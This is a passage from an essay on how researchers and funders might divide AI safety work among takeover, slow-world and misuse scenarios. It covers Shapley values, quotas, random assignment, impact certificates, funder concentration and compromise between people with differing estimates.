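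The comparison is easiest when the people know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague named Matt were each deciding whether to run the organization or take a well-paid job and donate. They compared the two ways of dividing these roles. Todd seemed likely to be the better chief executive and Matt had the higher earning potential, so Todd ran the organization. They also considered which jobs they would enjoy.

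Most jobs have many more than two candidates. A job seeker writes in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that every new role on the organization's job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. If this impression is accurate, employers can replace most people easily, but the people they reject may have nowhere useful to go, which would make the last term in the Amy and Bob formula small.

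In that situation, the job itself is scarce. Sempere gives the example of a job worth 100 units, with several equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, the employer's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3. (His published figures for seven applicants, 85.7 and 2.4, are the figures for six. The correct figures for seven are 87.5 and 1.8.) A funder who thinks too few people work on misuse may therefore achieve more by paying for new jobs in that area than by persuading applicants to prefer the existing ones.

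Surveys can cover more of the field than one employer can, but in less detail. To be useful here, a survey has to cover both the skills organizations need and the skills people in the field already have. 80,000 Hours has surveyed organizations about their needs, and it planned to ask them to predict shortages five years ahead, because a shortage can disappear while people are training to fill it. Something like this happened with operations work in effective altruism. Career advisers publicized a shortage in 2018, more people became interested, and competition for the jobs increased. But people who had hired for these jobs disagreed about how serious the shortage had been, and even about whether it had existed.

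Public headcounts would help Nadia only if they sorted people by scenario, which the existing ones don't. They should also include people who have accepted jobs but not started, since out-of-date numbers led the fifty newcomers in the earlier example to crowd into work on takeover.

A headcount can't solve the coordination problem when work on a scenario achieves nothing until five people join. 80,000 Hours points out that solving it requires common knowledge, where each person knows the others will move too. A conditional list could provide this by letting researchers sign up to work on the slow world only if four others did the same. Nobody would have to leave a job until the fifth person signed.

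### Quotas, reserved money and random choice

Fellowship programs and funders can affect the allocation more directly. A fellowship could reserve a share of its places for each scenario, and a funder could do the same with its budget. To set the shares exactly, they would need to know the weights and how fast returns diminish, the two things people disagree about most.

Setting a small minimum for each scenario requires much less knowledge. If all 100 researchers would otherwise work on takeover, reserving five places each for the slow world and misuse raises the total from 10.00 to 11.61 with square-root returns. If returns diminish more slowly, as in the earlier calculation with a = 0.8, the total still rises by 0.6 percent. Reserving places lowers the total if a new group needs many people to get started. For example, if the first 20 people in each scenario spend all their time on setup,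 the ten people in reserved places achieve nothing and the total falls by 6 percent.

Someone also has to check that a quota is being met, but MATS, the research fellowship, doesn't break down its alumni figures by scenario. Applicants could describe the same project differently to qualify for a reserved place, since much research on language models is relevant to both takeover and misuse.

Among funders, Coefficient Giving already reports its biosecurity grants separately from its AI grants. That is close to a reserved budget for one form of misuse, although some of those grants would also help against a misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that a donor instead fund any project that is clearly better than a common minimum standard, until the project has enough money or the donor has covered half its funding gap. A donor who specializes in misuse would then only need to compare proposals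 with the standard, and wouldn't have to read every proposal about takeover. But donors have to agree on the standard, and if they undervalue work on misuse when they set it, the specialist will reject good projects.

People can also choose their work at random in set proportions, so that a researcher who thinks 14 percent of the field should work on misuse gives herself a 14 percent chance of doing so. This requires the same target shares as a quota, but no administrator and no knowledge of what others are currently doing. If each of the fifty newcomers had chosen takeover with 78 percent probability, the slow world with 14 percent and misuse with 8 percent, the average shortfall would have been about 0.1 percent instead of 0.9 percent.

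Random choice works less well in a small group. Ten researchers should split 7/2/1, but if each chooses at random in those proportions, there is a 35 percent chance that nobody works on misuse, and the average loss is between 4 and 5 percent. Random choice also ignores fit, so Nadia shouldn't use it when she is twice as productive as the average misuse researcher. The method suits students and generalists who have no strong reason to prefer one scenario.

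### Paying for results

With impact certificates, people do the work first and then sell a certificate for the good it did. Buyers can resell the certificates, so investors have a reason to pay early for work that later buyers will value. 80,000 Hours thinks this could be more efficient than how nonprofits raise money now, but warns of many complications. When 80,000 Hours wrote about comparative advantage, no such market existed on a significant scale, and it wasn't sure how well one would work.

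In principle, certificates could give AI safety the prices it lacks. Suppose final buyers will pay for the good that people's work did in whichever scenario turns out to be real. An investor who gives takeover a 20 percent chance and a leverage of 5 should then offer the scenario's weight, 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, for the first unit of takeover work. Later units do less good and should sell for less, so people could also tell from the price when a scenario is getting crowded.

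However, the final buyers would have a nearly impossible job. If takeover succeeds, there may be nobody left to pay. If it doesn't happen, buyers have to decide whether research prevented it or it was never going to happen. Certificates should work better for contributions whose effects people can see within a few years, such as a security tool that developers adopt.

### The risk from one dominant funder

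Each of these methods depends on somebody's estimates, and one funder's estimates may count for more than everyone else's. 80,000 Hours, which would like funding to be more diverse, says that Coefficient Giving provides most of the money given under the banner of effective altruism. (Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.) That claim isn't specific to AI safety, but Coefficient Giving's planned AI safety funding for 2026 would also make up over half of the total for the 11 funders counted earlier, if both figures cover the same kinds of grants.

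Having more funders helps only if they form their own estimates. Suppose one funder pays for all 100 researchers and misjudges the weight of takeover. The true weight is 1.0, but the funder is equally likely to believe it is 2.0 or 0.5. It puts about 90 people on takeover if it believes 2.0 and 36 if it believes 0.5, and loses 4.6 percent of the possible value on average. If four equal funders make the same kind of error independently, some of their errors cancel, and the average loss falls to 1.3 percent. If all four rely on the same adviser, they share the same error, and the average loss is again 4.6 percent.

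Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them will support a harmful project. 80,000 Hours describes this as the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas illustrate with scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Similarly, if each of ten funders has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful biosecurity project for a good one, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will support it. For risky projects, 80,000 Hours suggests going with the median view. Funders could follow that rule for dangerous research and still act independently on everything else.

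A large funder can also give small ones a reason to hide their plans. In 2014, GiveWell described a donor who intended to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. In Sempere's rounded figures, GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6 million, while the donor favored a maximum of $8 million. If the donor revealed the plan, GiveWell would recommend less for SCI, leaving its total at about $6 million. The donor could raise that total to $7 million by keeping quiet until the end of the giving season.

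Sempere proposes that they split the gain from cooperation equally, which in the simplest case gives SCI $6.5 million. A small funder who cares more about misuse than Coefficient Giving does could face the same choice. If each honest announcement causes the large funder to withdraw an equal amount, small funders will stop announcing their plans, and public information about the field's allocation will get worse.

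### Compromise between people who disagree

People who disagree about the weights can still agree on who should do what. In the earlier example from 80,000 Hours, someone values option A at 10 units and option B at 11, while the rest of her community values A at 30 and B at 10. She could ask for a favor in return for choosing A, and the others should easily find one worth more to her than the unit she gives up. Choosing A without a bargain is simpler, but it relies on other people eventually returning the favor.

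She may not need a favor. If she gives the others' estimates just 5 percent of the weight in her own judgment, A has the higher expected value. But if she valued B at 25 instead of 11, she would have to give their estimates 43 percent of the weight to favor A. So compromise is easy to justify when a person is nearly indifferent, and much harder when she thinks the community is making a serious mistake.

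How much weight other people's estimates deserve depends partly on how they reached them. 80,000 Hours warns about information cascades in reputations, where one person's bad impression spreads until several people seem to have formed it separately. Estimates of leverage can spread the same way. A researcher who compromises should therefore keep telling people her own estimate and her reasons for it, even while she works on the scenario they favor. Otherwise her choice of job will look like further evidence for a view she doesn't hold.

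### Can people work well on a scenario they doubt?

A person can think a scenario is unlikely and still be eager to work on it. Many alignment researchers who focus on unusually bad scenarios are in this position because they believe their work matters most there. They differ from someone who takes a job as a compromise and privately thinks it matters less.

The second attitude is more likely to cause trouble. 80,000 Hours expects people with good personal fit to be more satisfied and to stay longer. It also notes that an employer can't fully supervise work such as research, so even a small difference in aims can lead an employee to do quite different work from what the employer wants. Someone in a misuse group who is keen to work on takeover could gradually choose projects that are really about takeover, without deciding to neglect the job.

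How much this matters for Nadia depends on how much less productive she would be on misuse. If Paul is certain to join the new project, she could lose up to 28 percent of her productivity before takeover became the better choice for her. But after a loss of 10 percent, she would be no better than Paul at misuse work, and the misuse group would have no reason to prefer her. If she expects a loss that large, she should tell the group before it turns Paul down.

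A field can avoid part of the problem by starting with people who already favor working on a neglected scenario. Researchers disagree about the weights, so some probably think misuse or a slow world deserves the most work, and they can take those jobs without compromising. The next best candidates are people like Nadia, who ranks misuse below takeover but still thinks one more person would do nearly as much good working on misuse.
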